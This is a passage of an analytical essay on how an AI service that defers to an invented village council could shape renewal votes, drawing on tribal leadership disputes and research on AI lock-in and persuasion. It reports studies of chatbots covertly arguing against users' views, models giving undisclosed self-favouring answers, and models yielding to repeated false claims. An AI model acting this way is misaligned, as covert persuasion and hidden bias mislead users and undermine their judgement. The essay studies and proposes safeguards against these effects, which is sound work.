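An outsider may face two bodies that each claim to have followed the proper custom. The Cayuga Nation's council split in 2004, and the two sides eventually held three seats each. Both sides accepted that the council had to act by consensus, which Clint Halftown's side described as being "of one mind". Five members agreed to remove Halftown as the nation's representative to the US government, but two later withdrew their consent, and the Bureau of Indian Affairs left him in place.

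In 2011 the clan mothers replaced Halftown and two of his allies on the council. The bureau recognised the new council, but in 2014 the Interior Board of Indian Appeals cancelled the decision without considering who was right. It held that the bureau may settle a leadership dispute only when a current federal task requires it, such as approving a contract. Possible future trouble and the convenience of other agencies are not sufficient reasons. But once the federal government has to act, it may not leave a tribe without a government by recognising two councils or none.

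The service could follow much the same rule. If two groups of elders both claim renewal, it can tell a bereaved household what each group says about mourning and let the household choose. The dispute affects the service only when a booking depends on it, for example when the two groups have promised the same burial plot to different families. The service can then refer that plot to the tellers without deciding who the rightful elders are.

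The bureau tried a different solution in California, where three factions had been fighting for control of the Picayune Rancheria of Chukchansi Indians for more than three years. According to *BIA issues decision in Chukchansi Tribe leadership dispute* (2014), the bureau temporarily dealt with a council of seven that included all three people who claimed to be in control. The AI service could similarly follow only the rulings that the rival groups share. If both groups of elders still wanted the same menu on fast days, the kitchen could keep serving it.

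If any rival claim could suspend the service's deference, a single unhappy relative could suspend it with a letter. The record should specify who can make such a claim. It might require the support of three family heads or 50 adults.

### How interim recognition favours the incumbent

In 2015 both Cayuga factions asked the bureau to change existing contracts. The bureau did not want to interpret Cayuga law, so it went back to the last undisputed council, from 2006, with Halftown as its representative. It described this as a temporary step to give the nation time to settle the matter itself.

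Reverting to the last undisputed leadership favours whoever held office before the dispute, even though it sounds neutral. A leader removed by the people entitled to remove him only has to contest the removal. Because the last undisputed leadership included him, he then represents the community again and can draw its money. While this lasts, he has little reason to settle, and he can prepare for the next test of support from a much better position than his rivals.

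A year later, Halftown's group proposed the mail-in poll and asked the bureau for technical help. The bureau had turned down similar proposals in 2005, 2012 and 2014, but this time it agreed. Of the nation's 392 adults, 237 signed statements supporting both the process and Halftown's council. The bureau then recognised that council. In 2019 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the decision reasonable, partly because so many people had signed even though the traditional leaders had urged them not to take part.

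Sixty per cent of all adults is substantial support, well above the 41% that the invented council won. On this basis, the Cayuga Nation's recognised government says on its website that no leadership dispute exists. But people signed a statement written by one faction rather than choosing between two names in a secret ballot. Some of the other 155 may have opposed Halftown, while others may only have objected to the method. Nobody can tell how many would have signed if he had not been the US government's recognised contact for the previous 13 years. Sam George, a traditional chief, told the Forge Project that he would ask the US government to recognise its error.

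The bureau's sources of information can add to the incumbent's advantage. Marilyn Carlton won the election for chief of the Aroostook Band of Micmac Indians in Maine in 2007 but never took office, because a regional director of the bureau backed the incumbents from 2005. The department's inspector general found that the director seemed to have no basis for this, according to *BIA won't communicate with 'dissident' tribal factions*. The director said he had to rely on what the incumbents and their lawyer told him.

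The Nooksack case shows a better way to use past decisions. The department continued to recognise decisions that the council had made before 24 March 2016, but not the authority of councillors whose terms had ended. Since the courts followed the department, the council could not sue in the tribe's name. Fourteen months after the department's first letter, the tribe held an acceptable election. But members lost services while the money was frozen, and the council carried on with the removals anyway. The method also required more judgement than the department admitted. Roberts denied that he was interpreting the tribe's constitution, but he had to reject the council's argument that Nooksack law allowed councillors to stay on until an election.

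For the invented community, this suggests that the service should rely on the last undisputed rulings and give no new power to the last undisputed leaders. It should apply those rulings only under a narrow emergency rule like the one described earlier. The record should also specify whether elders or councillors may stay on after their term, so that nobody has to interpret custom during a crisis.

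Any interim arrangement also needs its own end date. In March 2018 the department recognised the Nooksack council until officials could certify the results of the next general election, according to the Nooksack Indian Tribe's *Nooksack Tribal Council Fully Recognized by U.S. Government* (2018). But the council had suspended that election, so it could have prolonged its recognition by delaying the vote. The tribe did vote in May, but a fixed limit of 90 days would have removed the temptation to delay.

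### Renewal without a ballot

A community can confirm an authority in other ways. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Challenges to Tribal Action Should Be Heard in Tribal Forums*, a guide to the appeals board's decisions, notes that even a general tribal meeting may be enough to settle a leadership dispute. Four methods could replace the count of votes in the attestation:

| Method | The deference continues if | What the AI service would need |
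|---|---|---|
| Customary assembly | an assembly confirms the elders before the end date | witnesses named in advance, who sign a statement that it met and what it decided |
| Consensus | everyone whose agreement custom requires gives it | a list of those people, and a rule for death, absence and changes of mind |
| No sustained objection | fewer than a set number of members still object after the elders have heard them | a private way to object, and a check that nobody objects twice |
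| Right to opt out | enough members stay under the elders' rulings | the ability to apply different rules to different households, and a count of those who have left |

An assembly is probably the easiest to fit into existing custom. The service cannot judge whether the right people called the assembly, or whether a murmur at the back meant dissent, so it has to rely on witnesses. They should come from different families, including at least one that has disagreed with the elders. If the witnesses contradict one another, the service should treat the renewal as disputed. But people at an assembly speak in front of their neighbours, so the 120 may keep quiet.

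When a community decides by consensus, an end date moves the veto from the incumbent's friends to the incumbent's opponents. The Cayuga council needed a consensus to remove Halftown, so a couple of people who changed their minds could keep him in place. If the service needed a consensus to renew its deference to the elders, a couple of people could end that deference. Such a community may find this unacceptable, since a single stubborn family head could cause a lapse every two years. It could allow a second meeting after a month and then accept the agreement of all but one or two people.

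The rule of no sustained objection is close to Madison's view that silence is tacit assent, except that it adds a date. It would disrupt hereditary authorities least, because nobody has to confirm them. But silence is weak evidence of assent where objecting is risky. Suppose deference ends if 100 adults object, and only one in five unhappy adults would object openly. Deference would then continue until 500 adults were unhappy with the elders. If half would object in private, it would end at 200. The service could easily collect private objections, but members would have to trust that the operator was not passing their names to the elders. A clerk from a neighbouring community might be a safer choice to collect them.

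The right to opt out is the most useful of the four for a minority. A long dispute in New Zealand shows why it has to work in practice. Ngāpuhi, a Māori people in the north, consists of many hapū, or kin groups, each with its own leaders. In February 2014 the government recognised the mandate of a single body, Tūhoronuku, to negotiate a settlement of all Ngāpuhi's historical claims. Hapū and groups of hapū brought most of the 15 claims against that decision to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates alleged breaches of the 1840 treaty between Māori and the Crown.

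In 2015 the tribunal found that the government had breached the treaty's principles by failing to protect hapū's ability to decide who would represent them and how. Tūhoronuku's structure gave them no effective way to withdraw, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Waitangi Tribunal releases inquiry report on Ngāpuhi mandate*. Waatea News' *Northern hapu look at options to Tuhoronuku* (2015) reported a complaint from the chair of one hapū, Ngāti Hine, that it had never endorsed Tūhoronuku and could not leave it.

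In *The Ngapuhi Mandate Inquiry Report*, the Waitangi Tribunal recommended that each hapū that wished to stay with Tūhoronuku be able to confirm or reject its own representatives, and that hapū that wished to leave have a workable way to do so and support afterwards. The tribunal did not tell the government to drop Tūhoronuku, but said it should continue to recognise the mandate only if a clear majority of the hapū representatives remained involved. This condition is in effect a renewal test without a general ballot, and it respects the groups through which Ngāpuhi already organise themselves.

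The invented community could copy it by letting any family leave the elders' mourning rule. The service would then apply that family's own custom to its rota. If more than half of the adults belonged to families that had left, the service would apply the elders' rule only to people who had asked for it. The 120 would get their seven days without having to persuade the other 880, which a renewal vote could not guarantee.

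This is a fair test only if leaving is easy. Many families will stay under the forty-day rule because it is the default, so the service should ask each bereaved household which custom it follows before changing the rota. The elders should not see a list of those who have left. Someone still has to speak for each family, and its members may disagree. If a grandfather wants forty days and his daughters want seven, the household faces the same dispute about authority, and the service should probably let each adult decide about their own shifts.

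Those who leave may also start at a disadvantage. Kelvin Davis, a member of parliament for the region, warned that if Ngāpuhi split into two groups, Tūhoronuku would be a step ahead in the negotiations, according to RNZ's *Ngāpuhi 'no closer to settlement'*. In the invented community, the service would have years of the elders' rulings on record, but the seven-day families' custom would be unwritten. Unless the service helped those families write it down, it would give them worse answers than it gave everyone else.

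Opting out works for mourning, but the community still needs a common decision on burial plots and the kitchen menu. For those, it would have to combine the right to leave with an assembly or one of the other methods.

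## The AI's influence on the renewal decision

However a community renews its council, the result depends on what members think when the end date arrives. By then they have spent a term consulting a service that follows the council. In the invented community, members ask the service how long people mourn, and some will later ask it whether to renew the council. This differs from Texas, where people did not ask the plumbing board whether the state should keep it.

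Human authorities, such as village priests, also shape the opinions by which people judge them. But people who hear a sermon learn what their neighbours thought of it, while the service gives every member the same answer in private, with nobody else there to object.

The rotas make the seven-day custom hard to see during one term, and renewal extends that effect into the next. Suppose a woman moves to the village in 2030 and asks the service how long people there mourn. It tells her forty days, and every rota she sees is based on forty days. In January 2031 she votes to renew because, as far as she knows, everyone wants the council's rule. The tellers count her vote correctly and send a valid attestation. The service then follows the council for two more years, and later newcomers learn the same thing.

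Safeguards on the date, wording and count of the vote would all have worked as intended here without solving the problem, because they don't protect the opinions behind the vote. As an easy partial remedy, the service could answer "the council's rule is forty days" instead of "people here mourn for forty days", so that she at least knows whose view she is hearing.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied a similar loop. They suggest that AI models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs. Eventually a whole population may hold one view too confidently to change it.

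In their mathematical model, an AI and many users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes her own imperfect observations and also hears the AI's estimate, which she treats as independent evidence. It is not independent, because the AI built it partly from her own reports, so she counts her opinion twice. The AI learns the result, and she counts it again. Let n be the number of users, a the weight the AI gives each user's report, and b the weight each user gives the AI's, where 1 means full trust. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the right answer if

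n × a × b > 1

and always does otherwise. With 1,000 users, it would be enough for a and b to be just over 3% each. But this assumes that the AI adds up the reports as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. If it treated the whole community as a single report, a would be 1/1,000, and the loop would take over only if members trusted the AI more than their own observations.

The model fits the council imperfectly. It assumes there is a correct answer, while a community's values are partly whatever its members come to hold. The model's users also never talk to one another. As long as the service defers to the council on mourning, it repeats a ruling made by nine people, whatever the community's members think. Community members' views affect what the service follows mainly when they vote, so the feedback loop completes about one cycle per term.

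Qiu and colleagues also used a small OpenAI model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised their own opinions. On all four topics, the group moved close to one extreme. For example, opinion on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg was evenly balanced at first and nearly unanimous after 200 rounds. The researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, so the simulation shows how lock-in could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

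The paper's real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. It measures how varied the users' own messages were on morality, politics and religion. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, which fits the hypothesis. But over the full year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the heaviest users were tracked individually, all six measures pointed downwards, but only two were statistically significant. The paper presents this evidence as preliminary, and the cause of the drops is uncertain. The data also show what people typed, which may differ from what they valued.

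In a newer experiment with real people, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents described an abstract shape to one another in pairs for 40 rounds. When one participant in eight was an AI, the group agreed slightly more than all-human groups did, and mostly used human terms such as "rabbit". When three in four were AIs, the group agreed about as strongly but used the agents' terms, such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". People at first resisted phrases from partners they took to be AIs, but adopted them as the phrases became common.

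People therefore can't tell from strong agreement who started it. The village has only one service, but it takes part in far more conversations than any villager. On the other hand, people have little reason to defend a description of a shape, while a family may care a great deal about how it buries its dead.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole loop in a real community. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) says that the part in which AI-shaped behaviour trains the next AI has not been studied. It adds that clean old data can protect a model's training but cannot make people's behaviour independent of AI again. Similarly, records from before 2027 would help the service retain the seven-day custom, but members would still have learnt about mourning from the rotas.

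### How far an AI can move opinion

The loop can occur without deliberate persuasion, but an operator or a council could add some. Research on persuasion gives a rough idea of how much difference an AI could make.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, covering four experiments and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. For professional canvassers the effect was 6.9 points, and the AI's was 5.9 points larger. In the fourth, the AI raised donations to a charity by about 21 pence out of a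 £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

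*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to use a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

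For a council with a two-year term, the last weeks before the vote are therefore probably the most dangerous. The effect of a persuasive conversation in spring 2027 would have mostly worn off by January 2029, but the effect of one on the night before the vote would not. The council won by 410 votes to 230, so it would have lost if about 14% of voters had changed sides. A 21-point shift is more than that, but it would require nearly everyone to have such a conversation and vote accordingly. Velez and colleagues stress that a chatbot cannot force people into a conversation.

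The slow effect is harder to estimate. A two-year term has 13 eight-week periods. If each added one point and nothing faded, the total would be 13 points, nearly enough to reverse that result. If the effect faded at the average rate in Hackenburg's follow-up, it would level off at about three points, enough to decide only a close vote. Fading may be faster at first, since *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that only 36% to 42% of an AI's effect remained after one month.

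In the research by Hackenburg's team and Velez's team, participants discussed public policy, which they could also hear about from newspapers and friends. Neither team studied the two questions that matter most here: how a service influences members when it draws up the rotas, so that they see only one custom in practice, and whether an AI can change what people believe their neighbours value. Changing those beliefs may be easier than changing people's own opinions, because people have fewer ways to check what their neighbours value. Villagers also talk to one another, which could spread the service's mistakes or correct them.

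Some evidence suggests that chatbots can change people's moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people talked with a chatbot about wrongdoing, such as a manager's promotion of an undeserving relative. The chatbot shifted their moral ratings in the direction it argued for, and the shift remained two weeks later. They rated it no more convincing than a neutral chatbot, which suggests they hadn't noticed the persuasion. However, the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway. The researchers report ruling out this drift as the explanation, but the sample is small.

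*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI could make people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but not more confident. If this also applies to views about customs, the service could make the seven-day families doubt themselves but could not easily make the council's supporters more devoted.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that no evidence of large persuasive effects has appeared outside research studies, even though every political campaign can use the technology. That is a good reason not to apply laboratory figures directly to a village. The argument is less reassuring about the loop, which works through rotas and repeated answers without anyone running a campaign.

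### Summaries and questions about the vote

Few members will read two years of rulings before they vote, so many will ask the service for a summary. Any summary will have the same gaps as the record, including requests that no one could make through the booking form.

A model's own leanings can also affect what it writes. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that several leading models gave answers biased by their values without acknowledging it. When users asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities to users considering investing in Anthropic than to those considering OpenAI. This doesn't show that a model would come to favour a council after following it for two years, but a tester could use the same method to check. They would give the service two copies of the record, with the names of the council and its opponents swapped in one, and compare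 the summaries.

Members will also ask the AI how to vote. The Center for Information Technology Policy at Princeton studied such questions around the US midterm elections, using participants' own ChatGPT accounts. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only two of 576 answers before the vote. A week after the vote, when participants asked whom they should have voted for, it named a better match in 34 of 616 answers. It also stopped citing the official source of voting information it had often cited before the vote.

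The researchers can't tell whether the date or the past tense made the difference. Either would be a problem for the community. If the date did, a member can get a recommendation by asking in October instead of January. If the tense did, a member can get one by asking whether the last renewal was a mistake.

Members might not question the AI's answer. *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟*, an article by the Lebanese broadcaster Al Jadeed, describes a Rutgers University study of about 74,000 people in the United States. They disputed the AI's answers in only 1.6% of conversations about politics, law and government, and asked for evidence in 0.22%. Some of the answers were presumably correct, so these figures don't measure gullibility.

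### Judging a disputed renewal

Ordinary software can check an attestation's signatures and dates. A language model might help interpret evidence, for example if two witnesses give different accounts of an assembly. But it should not settle a disputed renewal alone.

The dispute is about whether the service should keep following one of the parties, and the service's records are full of that party's rulings. A persistent faction may also change a model's answer by repeating its claims. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which users kept repeating a false statement. The most resistant model accepted the statement in 0.08% of its answers, and the least resistant in 12.3%. The losing side would also have less recourse against the service than against a human official, whom members can question and replace.

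The counter-argument is that the council may have appointed the human registrar. The Nooksack council dismissed its chief judge and made its own members the supreme court. An AI gains nothing from favors such as a good burial plot, and anyone with access can run it again on the same documents. But the operator writes the AI's instructions, and the council may have hired the operator, so the council could influence the AI too, perhaps less visibly.

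The community could require both the registrar and the AI to approve a renewal. Suppose a captured registrar accepts 30% of invalid renewals and the AI accepts 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both would accept only 3%. But more valid renewals would also be rejected. If each wrongly rejects 5% of them, nearly 10% would fail, so the community would also need a quick appeal to an outsider, such as the neighbouring clerk.

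The registrar's mistakes are independent of the AI's only if the registrar decides first. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that human oversight can become a rubber stamp when the machine supplies the options and the recommendation. The registrar should therefore write down a decision and the reasons for it before seeing the AI's.

### Equal treatment of both sides

The record could require the service to give the council's supporters and opponents equal space, recommend neither, and keep its answers about the vote short. Short answers matter because the AI lost its advantage over debaters when it had to write at human length and speed. The service should also have a standing instruction to be accurate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that such an instruction greatly reduced models' ability to promote conspiracy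 theories.

These rules are easy to write, but they make the service less helpful to a member who wants to think a question through. Equal space can also mislead members. If opponents falsely accuse the council of selling burial plots, the service should say that the accusation is false, and the opponents will probably call that bias. Neutrality in the last six months also cannot undo what members learnt in the eighteen months before.

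A warning might help with that, such as a reminder to members that the service has followed the council since 2027. In a study of 2,144 Americans, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which made it 28% less persuasive. But ChatGPT was correcting participants' misconceptions about economic policy, so the warning also made those corrections less effective.

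### A log of differing judgments

Before looking up a ruling, the service could record the answer it would give based on its own reading of the community's values. It would then follow the ruling and log both. Otherwise, nobody can tell how often it defers rather than simply agrees. If the log showed that it would have answered "seven days" for eight of the last 80 bereaved households, members would know which cases to examine.

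The rotas gradually change the service's own reading, so a log with fewer differences each year could mean either that members have come to agree with the council or that the service has learnt to match the council's views. The community could keep a copy of the model and records from the start of the first term and use that copy to make the second judgment, but the copy would miss any real change in members' views since then.

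Another option is to label each rota entry with the ruling that produced it, so that the service does not count forty-day absences as independent evidence of custom. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested models trained to track where reports came from, using a simulation in which an AI's reports came back to it through people who had added no new evidence. The training reduced the resulting drift and errors by 65% to 77% in one family of models and by 79% to 91% in another.

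Publishing the log could identify grieving families, so the public version should have the same protections as the record of refused requests. Campaigners could also use the log unfairly against the council. "The AI disagreed with the council 40 times" sounds damning, even though the AI may have been wrong most of those times. The tellers should therefore publish the questions on which the AI and the council differed, but no overall score.

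### A different system for renewal questions

A second AI, made by another company and not instructed to follow the council, could answer questions about the vote. The community would have to pay for it and agree on which one to use, and that choice could make a large difference. El Español's *El peligro de la irrupción de la IA en la campaña electoral* (2026) reports a Spanish study that put more than 1,200 election queries to five assistants. ChatGPT recommended a party or abstention in 43.2% of cases and Grok in 35.8%, while the others stayed neutral about 90% of the time.

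The second system would also know little about the village. If the operator gave it the old rotas, it could draw the same wrong conclusion.

The two sides should not each choose their own system. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same models on simulated feedback from mostly Democratic or mostly Republican users. The copies then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree. In a single test with a small model, pooling the feedback cut the difference from 32% to 4%. Two village systems that each learnt only from their own side might also come to give different answers. A shared system avoids this, but pooled feedback could hide the preferences of the 120.

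The tellers could instead answer questions themselves by telephone. This would be cheaper and easier to trust, but many members would probably still ask a chatbot.

### Trial periods without deference

All of these remedies leave the council's rule in force, so members still see only one custom in practice. A random trial would suspend the service's deference in a few cases. When a family is bereaved, a draw would decide whether the service applies the forty-day rule or describes both customs and lets the household choose. This would give the community the kind of evidence that a lapse produces without waiting for one.

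If 80 households were bereaved during a term and the draw picked one in four, a sample of only 20 would choose for themselves. Even if 12% of all households still preferred seven days, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the 20 did, and the number could easily be as high as five. One term could show that the custom survives, but it would take several terms to estimate how common it is.

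Two families grieving in the same week would also be treated differently because of a draw, which some would find offensive. Households should be able to decline, although this makes the results less reliable. The council could fairly object that the service now follows it only most of the time. And some choices would be hard to interpret, since forty days off the rota also means forty days without kitchen duty.

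The method does not work for every subject. Two families cannot test different rules on the same burial plot, though the kitchen could try another menu on randomly chosen fast days. A trial also would not fully remove the loop, because younger members of the seven-day families may not choose a custom they have never seen. The trial should start in the first months of the term, so that the tellers can include the results in the notice they send 180 days before the term ends.
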